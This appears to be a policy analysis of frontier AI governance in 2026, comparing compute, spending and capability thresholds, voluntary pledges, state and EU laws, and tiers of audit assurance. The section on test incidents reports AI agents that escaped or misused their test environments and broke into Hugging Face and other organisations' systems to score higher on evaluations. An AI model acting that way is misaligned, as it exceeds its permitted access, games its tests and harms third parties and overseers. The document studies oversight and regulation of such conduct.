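On this estimate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year. The uncertainty is large, mostly because the three families gave different values of *k*, and the full range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50. An older measurement, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), gives a slower rate. The compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. The table applies three rates to a capability that now takes 10^26 operations.

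| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (image classifiers, 2012–2019) | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | Over 4 years |
| 6 times (central estimate of Ho and colleagues) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 20 times (their estimate from LLaMA 3.1 alone) | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |

At the central rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train in December 2026 would take about 1.4 × 10^25 by January 2028, when Illinois's audit duty begins. Companies at the frontier will probably use the saved computation to build better models, so some of them may still cross the threshold. Companies behind them could match today's frontier while staying well below it.

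Dangerous capabilities may spread more slowly than this for two reasons. First, Ho and colleagues assume that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale, because they lack the data to test this. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a design that saves a factor of 4 at 10^25 operations saves only a factor of 1.1 at 10^20. A small developer may therefore gain little from a technique that greatly improved a large one's models. Second, Ho and colleagues measure capability with general tests, many of them in mathematics and reasoning, and skill with pathogens could follow a different course. Distillation could instead make capabilities spread faster, because distilled models, which Ho and colleagues excluded, can reach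 a given score with even less training of their own.

A fixed threshold is a problem even if the estimate is imprecise. At the slowest rate in the table, the compute needed for a given capability still falls by nearly two thirds in two years.

### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act would require an official to review its thresholds at least every two years. The official could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. Yet the bill would also require the official to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency".

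These provisions are poorly matched because a compute line can serve two purposes. A line meant to single out the few most advanced models should rise as developers use more computing, while one meant to cover every model that could help kill more than 50 people should fall as such models take less computing to train. The bill defines catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm, which calls for a line that can fall, but it lets the official only raise the line. If the official found in 2029 that a dangerous model now took 3 × 10^24 operations to train, the official could publish that finding but would have to wait for Congress to lower the line.

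The sponsors may have wanted to stop a future official from extending the law to start-ups. That aim is sensible, but the revenue and spending tests already achieve it. An official could lower the compute threshold to 10^24 without covering any company that had spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years. The European Commission, by contrast, can move its own threshold in either direction.

### Judging the company

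If compute is a poor guide to a model's capability, lawmakers could base regulation mainly on the developer instead. Dean Ball, whose private-governance plan the previous section described, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They would apply the duties to companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year. They argue that much of the risk depends on how a company behaves across all its work, including how well it protects its weights and how it uses unreleased models, and that the compute behind any one model is a poor measure of this.

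Kaplan's disclosure strengthens their case. The paper argues that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers use so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A developer that needs little compute to train its best model may still need an enormous amount to discover how to train it. Total research spending includes the experiments that a measure of the final run's compute leaves out. A spending test would also cover all of a large developer's models, whether they fall above or below the 10^26 line.

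Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, took this approach. It suggested covering developers with annual revenue of about $100 million or annual research or capital spending of about $1 billion. The company's June 2026 framework raised the revenue figure to $500 million and added a compute threshold of 10^25 operations. Combining financial and compute tests avoids covering, for example, a carmaker that spends $1 billion a year on driving software but never trains a general-purpose model that could help a terrorist.

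The compute threshold that Sacks criticised in Anthropic's draft bill was also 10^25 operations, 24/7 Wall St. reports. A rough calculation supports the worry about small companies. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A 10^25 threshold alone would therefore cover small companies, but most of them would be exempt if the law applied only to developers that also had $500 million of AI revenue or $1 billion of research spending.

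A test based on company spending would miss developers that are small but dangerous. At the central efficiency estimate, a training run that costs $140 million today would cost about $4 million in two years, even if chips became no cheaper. By then, a firm with 50 employees and no large backer might be able to build a model that only a very large company can build now. The test would still cover the first company to reach that capability, if that company was large. The public would then have perhaps a year or two before the first cheap copy appeared to learn what the model could do and prepare for it. That is a strong reason to regulate large developers, but it does little to justify regulating only them.

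### Judging what a model can do

A capability threshold is meant to measure danger directly. A law might list abilities such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into a well-defended network, and impose heavier duties on any developer whose model scores above a set level on tests of them. Those duties would apply only to dangerous models, whatever their size. Anthropic accepts that such a threshold may become necessary as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

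Deciding which developers must take the test is difficult. Requiring it of every developer would take away the exemption that start-ups get for being small, and requiring it only of large developers would leave the law dependent on size. A developer that wants to avoid being covered also has a reason to test its model half-heartedly.

Someone also has to choose the tests and passing scores, which is harder than calling for them. OpenAI has proposed a framework for federal regulation, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the framework explains how it would override state laws in much more detail than it explains the measurement methods and threshold definitions on which the rest depends.

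Some measures are easier to manipulate than others. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan answers, according to 机器之心, that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't buy a model for its loss. To lower its score on a broad capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie. A loss threshold could also pick out the wrong model. If it fell between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3, the law would cover GPT-4.5 but not o3, which is more capable.

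Kaplan and Pachocki were discussing how to slow frontier AI development, but the same weaknesses would affect a rule about which developers need an audit. A broad index is the better of the two measures, but because it is an average, it could miss a model that is mediocre at most things and excellent at designing toxins.

### Judging how people use it

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety precautions and independent audits for models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He wrote in his veto message that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system operated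 in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

The complaint about settings suggests a trigger based on use. Under such a rule, a hospital's diagnostic system would face strict requirements whatever the size of its model, and a system that recommends films would not. The EU's AI Act already regulates uses such as hiring and credit scoring this way, alongside its compute threshold for general-purpose models. The approach works well when the user is known and the harm arises from ordinary use. It does much less to prevent catastrophe, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon won't register that as the intended use, and a model could escape during a test, before it has been put to any use.

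Newsom's warning about small, specialised models is harder to answer. A lower compute threshold would not be enough, because the FRONTIER Act covers only models with a broad training set and a general range of outputs. A model trained only on genetic sequences would fall outside the bill even if its training took 10^27 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, had a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A legislature could adopt a similar threshold, which would address specialised biological models better than dropping the compute test for general ones.

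But the objection was a weak reason for a veto. If a law covers ten dangerous models and misses two, the public is still safer than with no law, unless the law reassures people so much that they take more risks with those two. Newsom offered no evidence that it would. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which uses the vetoed bill's compute threshold and adds a revenue test.

### What a size test saves

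Checking a company's size still costs little compared with testing its models. Suppose 500 companies train general-purpose models, and a proper test for dangerous capabilities costs $300,000 per company. Testing them all would cost $150 million. If a few questions about computing and spending reduce the list to 20, testing would cost $6 million, and the 480 smaller companies would avoid the expense.

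Excluding these companies saves $144 million, but it costs more than that if testing them would reduce the yearly chance of a $10 billion catastrophe by more than about 1.4 percentage points. The exemption is probably worthwhile as long as only very large companies can train the most dangerous models, but it becomes harder to justify each year that training gets cheaper.

A sensible law would use size to decide whom to examine first and the results of those examinations to decide who has the heaviest duties. On the evidence from Claude, the American compute line should come down to 10^25 or lower, with revenue or spending tests to protect start-ups. An agency should be able to move the line in either direction and to designate a smaller developer when it has evidence of a dangerous capability. The power to designate needs limits, such as published reasons and an appeal to a court.

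A badly placed threshold weakens mandatory audits as much as it weakens rules that officials enforce themselves. An Illinois auditor can't examine a developer that the statute leaves out. A voluntary pledge can cover more models, since a company can promise to have all its capable models audited, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But the White House accord covers only its six signatories, while the state laws would cover Microsoft or Amazon as soon as either trained a model above the threshold. Neither the accord nor the present state laws would cover a cheap but dangerous model from an unknown company. A legislature could change the threshold for all such companies at once, whereas the accord's supporters would have to find each one and persuade it to sign.

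## How voluntary pledges and binding laws have worked so far

AI companies have been making safety pledges to governments since 2023, so pledges have a longer record than laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers under the EU AI Act that August. Comparing the two approaches fairly means checking whether companies kept their pledges and obeyed the laws, and whether outsiders could tell.

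### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have both staff and outsiders look for dangerous behaviour in their models, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do.

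Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. They awarded a point for each indicator that a company had met, judging by the documents it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately assigned each of the 480 scores. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague promises caused much of the disagreement. It is hard to say, for example, what a company must do to keep a promise of "advancing privacy".

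The companies scored 53 per cent on average, though the published abstract of Wang and colleagues gives 52. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13. Five of the six companies that signed the White House accord in 2026 had also signed these earlier commitments. Those five averaged 71 per cent, ranging from 50 for Nvidia to 83 for OpenAI. The sixth, xAI, did not sign in 2023.

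Companies did much worse on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent, or eight of a possible 48 points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, met none.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guards its weights well but keeps quiet about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them unguarded. It may have good reason to keep quiet, since describing its defences could help a thief. If half of the 40 missing points reflect secrecy, the companies met 28 of the 48 indicators, or 58 per cent. The points they did earn are also uncertain, because they rest on the companies' own statements. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the signatories had never promised to publish evidence. The study therefore proves that, 15 months or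 more after most of the eleven companies signed, the public couldn't find out whether they had kept their word, but it doesn't prove that they broke it.

Some of the high scores also mean little. The best average, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them, but half of the companies had no models that generate audio or images, so they met the indicators by default. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but doing so also helps to advertise the models.

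It is also unclear whether the pledge changed companies' behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that followed averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, part of the score reflects what those companies would have done anyway. The evidence of an effect is better for sharing information with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, by giving the government's testing institute, now called CAISI, access to their models. This is a burdensome step that a company wouldn't take for publicity alone.

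### The Seoul commitments and changes to safety frameworks

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that was easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would define what levels of risk were intolerable, and it would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those levels. More companies joined later.

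The Paris summit deadline worked reasonably well. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published frameworks in the weeks before it. The French developer Mistral published none in time, and xAI published a draft, promised a final version within three months and took about six. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety report, which it published some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said that it was honouring them and had at first treated the release as experimental. The letter was the most serious consequence, and the dispute never reached anybody with the authority to settle it.

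Publishing a framework is a single act, whereas keeping to it can become expensive later. Companies have since changed their frameworks in both directions.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added the risk of models that manipulate people, and said more about models that might resist human control |
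| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to hold back more dangerous models until adequate safeguards were ready, whatever its competitors did; added regular public reports on risk |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Was rewriting its framework after its models broke into another company's systems |

The two changes that weakened a framework had the same justification, that a company gains little safety by restraining itself while its competitors carry on. Supporters of binding rules describe this collective action problem, and it affected two of the companies that Wang and colleagues scored highest. Anthropic's change is hard to classify. A risk report every few months gives outsiders more to check than a dramatic promise about the future, but the promise Anthropic dropped was the kind that matters most if a model turns out to be dangerous.

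California now requires large developers to explain material changes to their frameworks, according to McGuireWoods (2025), which makes it harder to weaken them quietly. However, the requirement applies to the framework that a company publishes to comply with the law, and Anthropic wrote a separate document for that purpose in December 2025. A company can keep its more ambitious promises in a different document, where it is freer to drop them.

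### AI agents that left their test environments

The most useful evidence on disclosure comes from an incident in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced that an unusually automated attack had hit its systems over a weekend. It had reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in an isolated environment. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and took information that helped them score higher.

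Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI missed several signs, some of them weeks before the breach, that its models were escaping from their test environments. A member of OpenAI's staff told Booth that the company closely monitors agents on its internal coding platform, but by default didn't monitor models under evaluation, which run on a separate system. The models under evaluation also had the fewest restrictions.

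Other disclosures soon followed.

| Disclosed in 2026 | By whom | What happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Models under test entered Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face had announced the attack five days earlier |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Claude models entered the systems of three organisations | Anthropic reviewed its test records after OpenAI's disclosure |
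| 4 August | UK AI Security Institute | Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet | The institute was running its own tests |
| 5 August | Meta | A model under test hacked another company | A testing contractor had made the same error as in Anthropic's cases |
| 9 September | Anthropic | A Claude model had entered a fourth organisation's systems in January | Anthropic was collecting records to share with METR, an outside evaluator |

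The cases differ in how much the models did on their own. OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment. The models at Anthropic and Meta had internet access by mistake, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). The contractor, Irregular, said that Meta's model did not escape from a closed environment. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The British institute had deliberately given its model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). That institute is part of the government, so public testers can lose control of a model too.

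No law required any of the companies to tell the public. They had not specifically promised to report such incidents either, as the 2023 commitment on sharing information was much more general. But Hugging Face had already told the public and the police about the attack, so OpenAI risked a worse scandal if someone else traced it. This case does not show that OpenAI would have disclosed a breach that no victim had noticed.

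Anthropic's conduct is better evidence for the voluntary approach. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents the company found by searching its own records and encourages other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did in a test) and missed the January incident. After finding it, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company found nothing else as serious. In October, it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which no current law would have required. The report describes much milder cases, some on websites of American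 government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency before publishing it.

The January incident also shows a limit that pledges and reporting laws share. Anthropic disclosed it about eight months after it happened, because the company didn't know about it until August. A rule that developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it doesn't cover incidents they haven't discovered. To be effective, a reporting duty must come with a duty to monitor models closely enough to notice incidents.

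The federal government also took a voluntary approach. In the week of Meta's disclosure, the White House invited the leading companies to discuss its framework for testing models before release. Officials told developers that the framework wouldn't cover open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron, whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is odd on safety grounds, since a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after discovering a problem.

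### Why the state laws did not apply

California's SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems, but the state said the incident didn't meet the threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The incidents at Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger the law either.

The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident. As the National Law Review describes it, this includes losing control of a frontier model, if that causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls, if that materially increases catastrophic risk. The models at Hugging Face injured nobody. They did get around OpenAI's controls, and someone could argue that a model able to do this makes a catastrophe more likely. But in both SB 53 and the Illinois law, catastrophic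 risk means mass casualties or enormous damage, which is far more serious than a theft of test material.

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, told Booth that legislators had set the reporting threshold so high that "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". Regulators could often learn most from near misses, in which a model does something alarming but nobody dies. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for this reason. If AI developers report only catastrophes, the public will learn about a weakness only after it has caused one.

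Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, says the stronger version that the legislature first passed would have required disclosure of the incident. He blames lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker version that the governor signed. He welcomed OpenAI's decision to disclose but wrote that "the law shouldn't give them a choice." Bores has an interest in defending the original bill, but he is right that the final text let the company decide whether to disclose.

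OpenAI had also opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wants the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording would cover the Hugging Face incident and add the duty to monitor that the law lacks. OpenAI's change of position is some evidence for the gradual approach to legislation, in which a weak law comes first and an incident reveals what to fix. But this approach depends on the legislature acting, and the first incident may not be mild.

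### California's first year of SB 53

Part of SB 53's record is easy to check because anyone can see whether a developer has published its framework and release reports. By requiring publication, the law has turned the main Seoul promise into a legal duty, at least for the companies it covers.

Developers send the rest, namely incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use, through a confidential channel described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The office must begin publishing yearly summaries of the incidents by 1 January 2027. Johnson (2025) reported for the news organisation CalMatters that these summaries will be anonymous. The public therefore won't learn which models were involved or whether multiple incidents came from the same company.

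The attorney general has announced no penalty under SB 53. The closest thing to a test case came in February 2026, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without some of the safeguards the framework required. OpenAI denied this and argued that those safeguards were required only for models that could also act independently for long periods. The dispute was over the meaning of a sentence OpenAI had written. The company's own reading would have been final under a voluntary pledge, but SB 53 allows the attorney general to ask a court to decide. The attorney general hasn't publicly done so.

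A year without penalties may mean that every company complied, that the state found violations and settled them quietly, or that nobody checked. Outsiders can't tell which, so the law shares some of the weakness of the 2023 pledges. But a California official receives reports, which the Biden White House never did. Wang and colleagues found that the 2023 pledges created no mechanism for monitoring whether companies carried them out.

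Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, set a more modest standard for SB 53. They see the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for future policy, because legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules and those who wait may leave people unprotected. By that standard, the published frameworks are a success, but the incident reporting is so far a disappointment because the year's best-known incidents fell outside it. Singer and colleagues also want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to build its capacity to evaluate models.

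### The European Commission's first case

Europe has gone further in a shorter time. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. By 14 October, its AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of how the EU would enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

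According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report, the AI Office first reviewed the documents that the companies had disclosed voluntarily and judged them insufficient. This is the clearest case so far of a law adding something to voluntary disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic had each published long accounts, but the regulator had different concerns, such as whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. A journalist could have asked the same question, but a company can be fined for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading answers.

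On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

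It may find that hard to establish. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers therefore dispute whether the Act applies at all. But the Act also requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. That duty would mean little if it excluded work inside the laboratory. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

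The text supports both readings, so the Court of Justice may have to decide between them, which could take years. If the companies win, the European law will have the same gap that OpenAI has asked California to close. Even so, the Commission has already obtained replies from two companies, and under a pledge it could not have compelled them to reply.

### Staff, money and delays

A regulator needs people who can understand the replies it receives. In 2025 the Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125, including lawyers, economists and assistants. The office also promotes the use of AI and coordinates other parts of the AI Act. Only a fraction of its staff can work on the safety of frontier models.

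CAISI has had much less money. In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute that was later renamed CAISI. By Thomas's estimate of what good AI engineers cost, the full amount would pay for ten of them for a year and leave nothing for computers. A company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, which is more than 300 times as much per year. CAISI does not need to match that, because testing a model costs far less than building one. But it now has testing agreements with five developers, and $10 million is only $2 million for each.

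California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, also deals with earthquakes and wildfires. It competes for specialists with New York's new office and with the AI companies. One writer of the Carnegie report has since joined the California office, another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has moved to OpenAI.

Laws have also been slow to take effect. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models was due in May 2025 but came out that July. The Commission could not enforce developers' duties until a year after they began, and OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems at least three weeks before then. The Seoul signatories, by contrast, had nine months to write their frameworks, and many met the deadline. Speed is an advantage of pledges, though the Commission sent its first known requests to the two companies only ten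 weeks after it gained the power to do so.

### What the comparison can show

The table sets out the four records as they stood in early December 2026.

| | Started | What the public can check | Most serious known consequence for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Whatever companies choose to publish | A low score in an academic study |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Whether a framework exists and what it contains | Public criticism |
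| SB 53 | January 2026 | Frameworks and release reports, but not incident reports | No announced penalty |
| EU enforcement powers | August 2026 | Very little so far | Requests for information, with formal investigations possible |

Four months is too short to judge a law by its penalties, so the last column doesn't establish that the EU has done better. EU competition cases often take years. The pledges have had longer to succeed or fail, so more of their failures are known. By 2029, the laws will probably have a longer list of failures too.

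The duties also overlap, which makes it hard to tell whether a pledge or a law led to good behaviour. Anthropic publishes a safety framework, as it promised in Seoul and as California requires. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's code of practice, which is voluntary but tied to the AI Act. When such a company tests a model carefully, it may be keeping a promise, obeying a law, protecting its reputation or all of these. A study like Wang and colleagues', if repeated today, would credit the pledge even where the law had caused the behaviour.

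Companies also make pledges when they expect laws. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force, and companies signed the 2026 accord in the same month that senators were drafting a bill to let the government block unsafe models. If the prospect of a law makes companies promise more and keep their promises better, a good record under pledges is partly a reason to keep a law under consideration, and doesn't show that the law is unnecessary. Pledges also influence laws. SB 53 requires the kind of framework that companies had already learned to write voluntarily, and it would have been harder to draft in 2022.

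Pledges can outlast government rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report safety tests of their largest models to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies' commitments remained in place. Nobody enforces these commitments, so they aren't worth much more than a revoked order, but some companies continued to keep them.

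Pledges have worked well for getting companies to publish documents and poorly for holding them to commitments that became burdensome. The evidence for this is fairly solid because the changes to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks are public. There is much less evidence that laws make companies disclose more of their dangerous incidents. In 2026 companies disclosed the important incidents without any legal duty, and the American law written for the purpose didn't apply because of a faulty definition. A legislature can correct that definition, but governments have no such power over a company's pledge. The European requests suggest that a regulator can get answers that companies didn't volunteer, but the Commission hasn't published them, so outsiders can't yet judge how much they added.

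Better evidence should arrive soon. From January 2027, observers can compare the accord's six signatories with Microsoft and Amazon, which didn't sign it, to see which companies' outside checks yield published findings. The comparison would have to account for companies choosing whether to sign. California would provide a cleaner test if it adopted OpenAI's amendment, which would require every large developer there to look for incidents like those of the summer. A sharp rise in reports from companies that had disclosed none before would mean that voluntary disclosure had missed many incidents.

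## Whether outside auditors can find and report what matters

A published audit finding is useful only if the auditor is competent enough to recognise a danger, can see the evidence, and is independent enough to report the danger even if the company doesn't want to hear about it. A law can give the auditor access to a company's records and change who chooses the auditor, but it can't quickly create expertise.

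### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. Audits at the higher levels take longer and require the company to give the auditor access to more of its systems.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can find | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1 (limited)** | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents, usually over some weeks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in the paperwork | Most of what the company says about itself |
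| **AAL-2 (moderate)** | Parts of the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs and computing records, past incidents and interviews with staff, over months | Negligence, cherry-picked test results and differences between policy and practice | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
| **AAL-3 (high)** | The full workings of every model, and any process or decision the auditor asks about, over several years | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
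| **AAL-4 (very high)** | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, the computing hardware and unannounced inspections, continuously | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | That nobody has a completely new way of cheating |

Suppose a developer says it has trained no model more capable than the one it sells. An AAL-1 auditor can do little more than record the statement. At AAL-2, the auditor compares it with a sample of the computing records, but will miss a training run that doesn't appear in the sample. An AAL-3 auditor accounts for all the company's large computing clusters, so a month of unexplained work on 20,000 chips would stand out. At AAL-4, the auditor also checks that nobody has forged the records.

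The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, depend on tools that aren't ready. An AAL-3 auditor needs a cryptographic record linking each model to the computing that produced it, and Brundage and colleagues consider such accounting technically difficult. The auditor also needs a way to test a model without being able to steal it and without the company seeing the questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for this, but only on small systems not in commercial use. AAL-4 would add hardware that can prove what it has been running. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. For now, they recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

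Any audit in the next year or so will therefore rest on the assumption that the company isn't lying, even if a law requires the audit and demands AAL-4. A legislature can make that assumption safer by punishing lies, as California and Illinois already do for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A manager who might mislead a voluntary evaluator has more reason to tell an auditor the truth if the attorney general can sue.

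Fees are a small obstacle for large developers. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate fees of $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

### When an accurate audit misleads

An auditor can assess an AI system correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company that runs it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen. The company may submit its best-behaved model while running a riskier one internally. It may relax a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. Two components that are safe separately may be dangerous when combined. The public product may be well defended while the servers that hold the model's weights are not.

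The first of these could easily have happened at OpenAI before its models broke into Hugging Face, because the company monitored its coding platform closely but didn't monitor models under evaluation by default. An auditor who examined only the coding platform in June could have written a favourable report that was entirely accurate.

A developer that commissions a voluntary audit can steer the auditor towards the coding platform, perhaps without meaning to, since the best-run systems usually have the best records. A law that fixes the audit's scope prevents this, but the legislature then has to name the right systems. Few people outside OpenAI would have thought in June to list the computers on which it tests models. It would be safer for the law to give the auditor the right to examine anything relevant to a concern, which is close to what AAL-3 requires.

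### How many people can do the work

Nobody keeps a register of qualified auditors, because AI auditing has no general accreditation scheme like the one for accountants. Brundage and colleagues proposed such a scheme in January, with different grades and specialities. In September, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that there were still no standards for evaluators who work inside AI companies.

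The few available signs suggest that qualified outside auditors are scarce. In February and March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, so four of the largest developers relied on the same evaluator at the same time. METR has since placed six people at Anthropic. If each of the accord's six signatories wanted a team of that size, they would need 36 people who understand frontier models well, don't work for a developer and can start within weeks.

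An audit also needs expertise in assurance, as well as in models. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that technical evaluators know how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence. Neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's job. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would profit from demand for accredited assessors, but the point is sound. An accountant could confirm that two managers approved a release but miss that the safety test they relied on was far too easy. A machine-learning researcher might notice the easy test but never ask whether the managers had the power to refuse. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists for the parts it can't do.

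Even good auditors are limited by the state of AI safety testing. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that there are many questions about it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If two competent teams test the same model and get different answers, the company, a regulator and a court each have a reason to believe the answer they prefer.

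Requiring audits by law helps increase the supply of auditors, but slowly. A firm that knows Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 can hire and train people for them, whereas a pledge that companies may drop is a poor basis for a five-year investment. But if the requirement takes effect before there are enough experts, developers will have to hire whoever is available, and Illinois has no licensing system to keep out unqualified auditors. Independence rules also reduce the supply. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period before someone who leaves an AI company can audit one, and AI companies employ many of the people who know how to do the work.

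### What METR learned from Anthropic's documents

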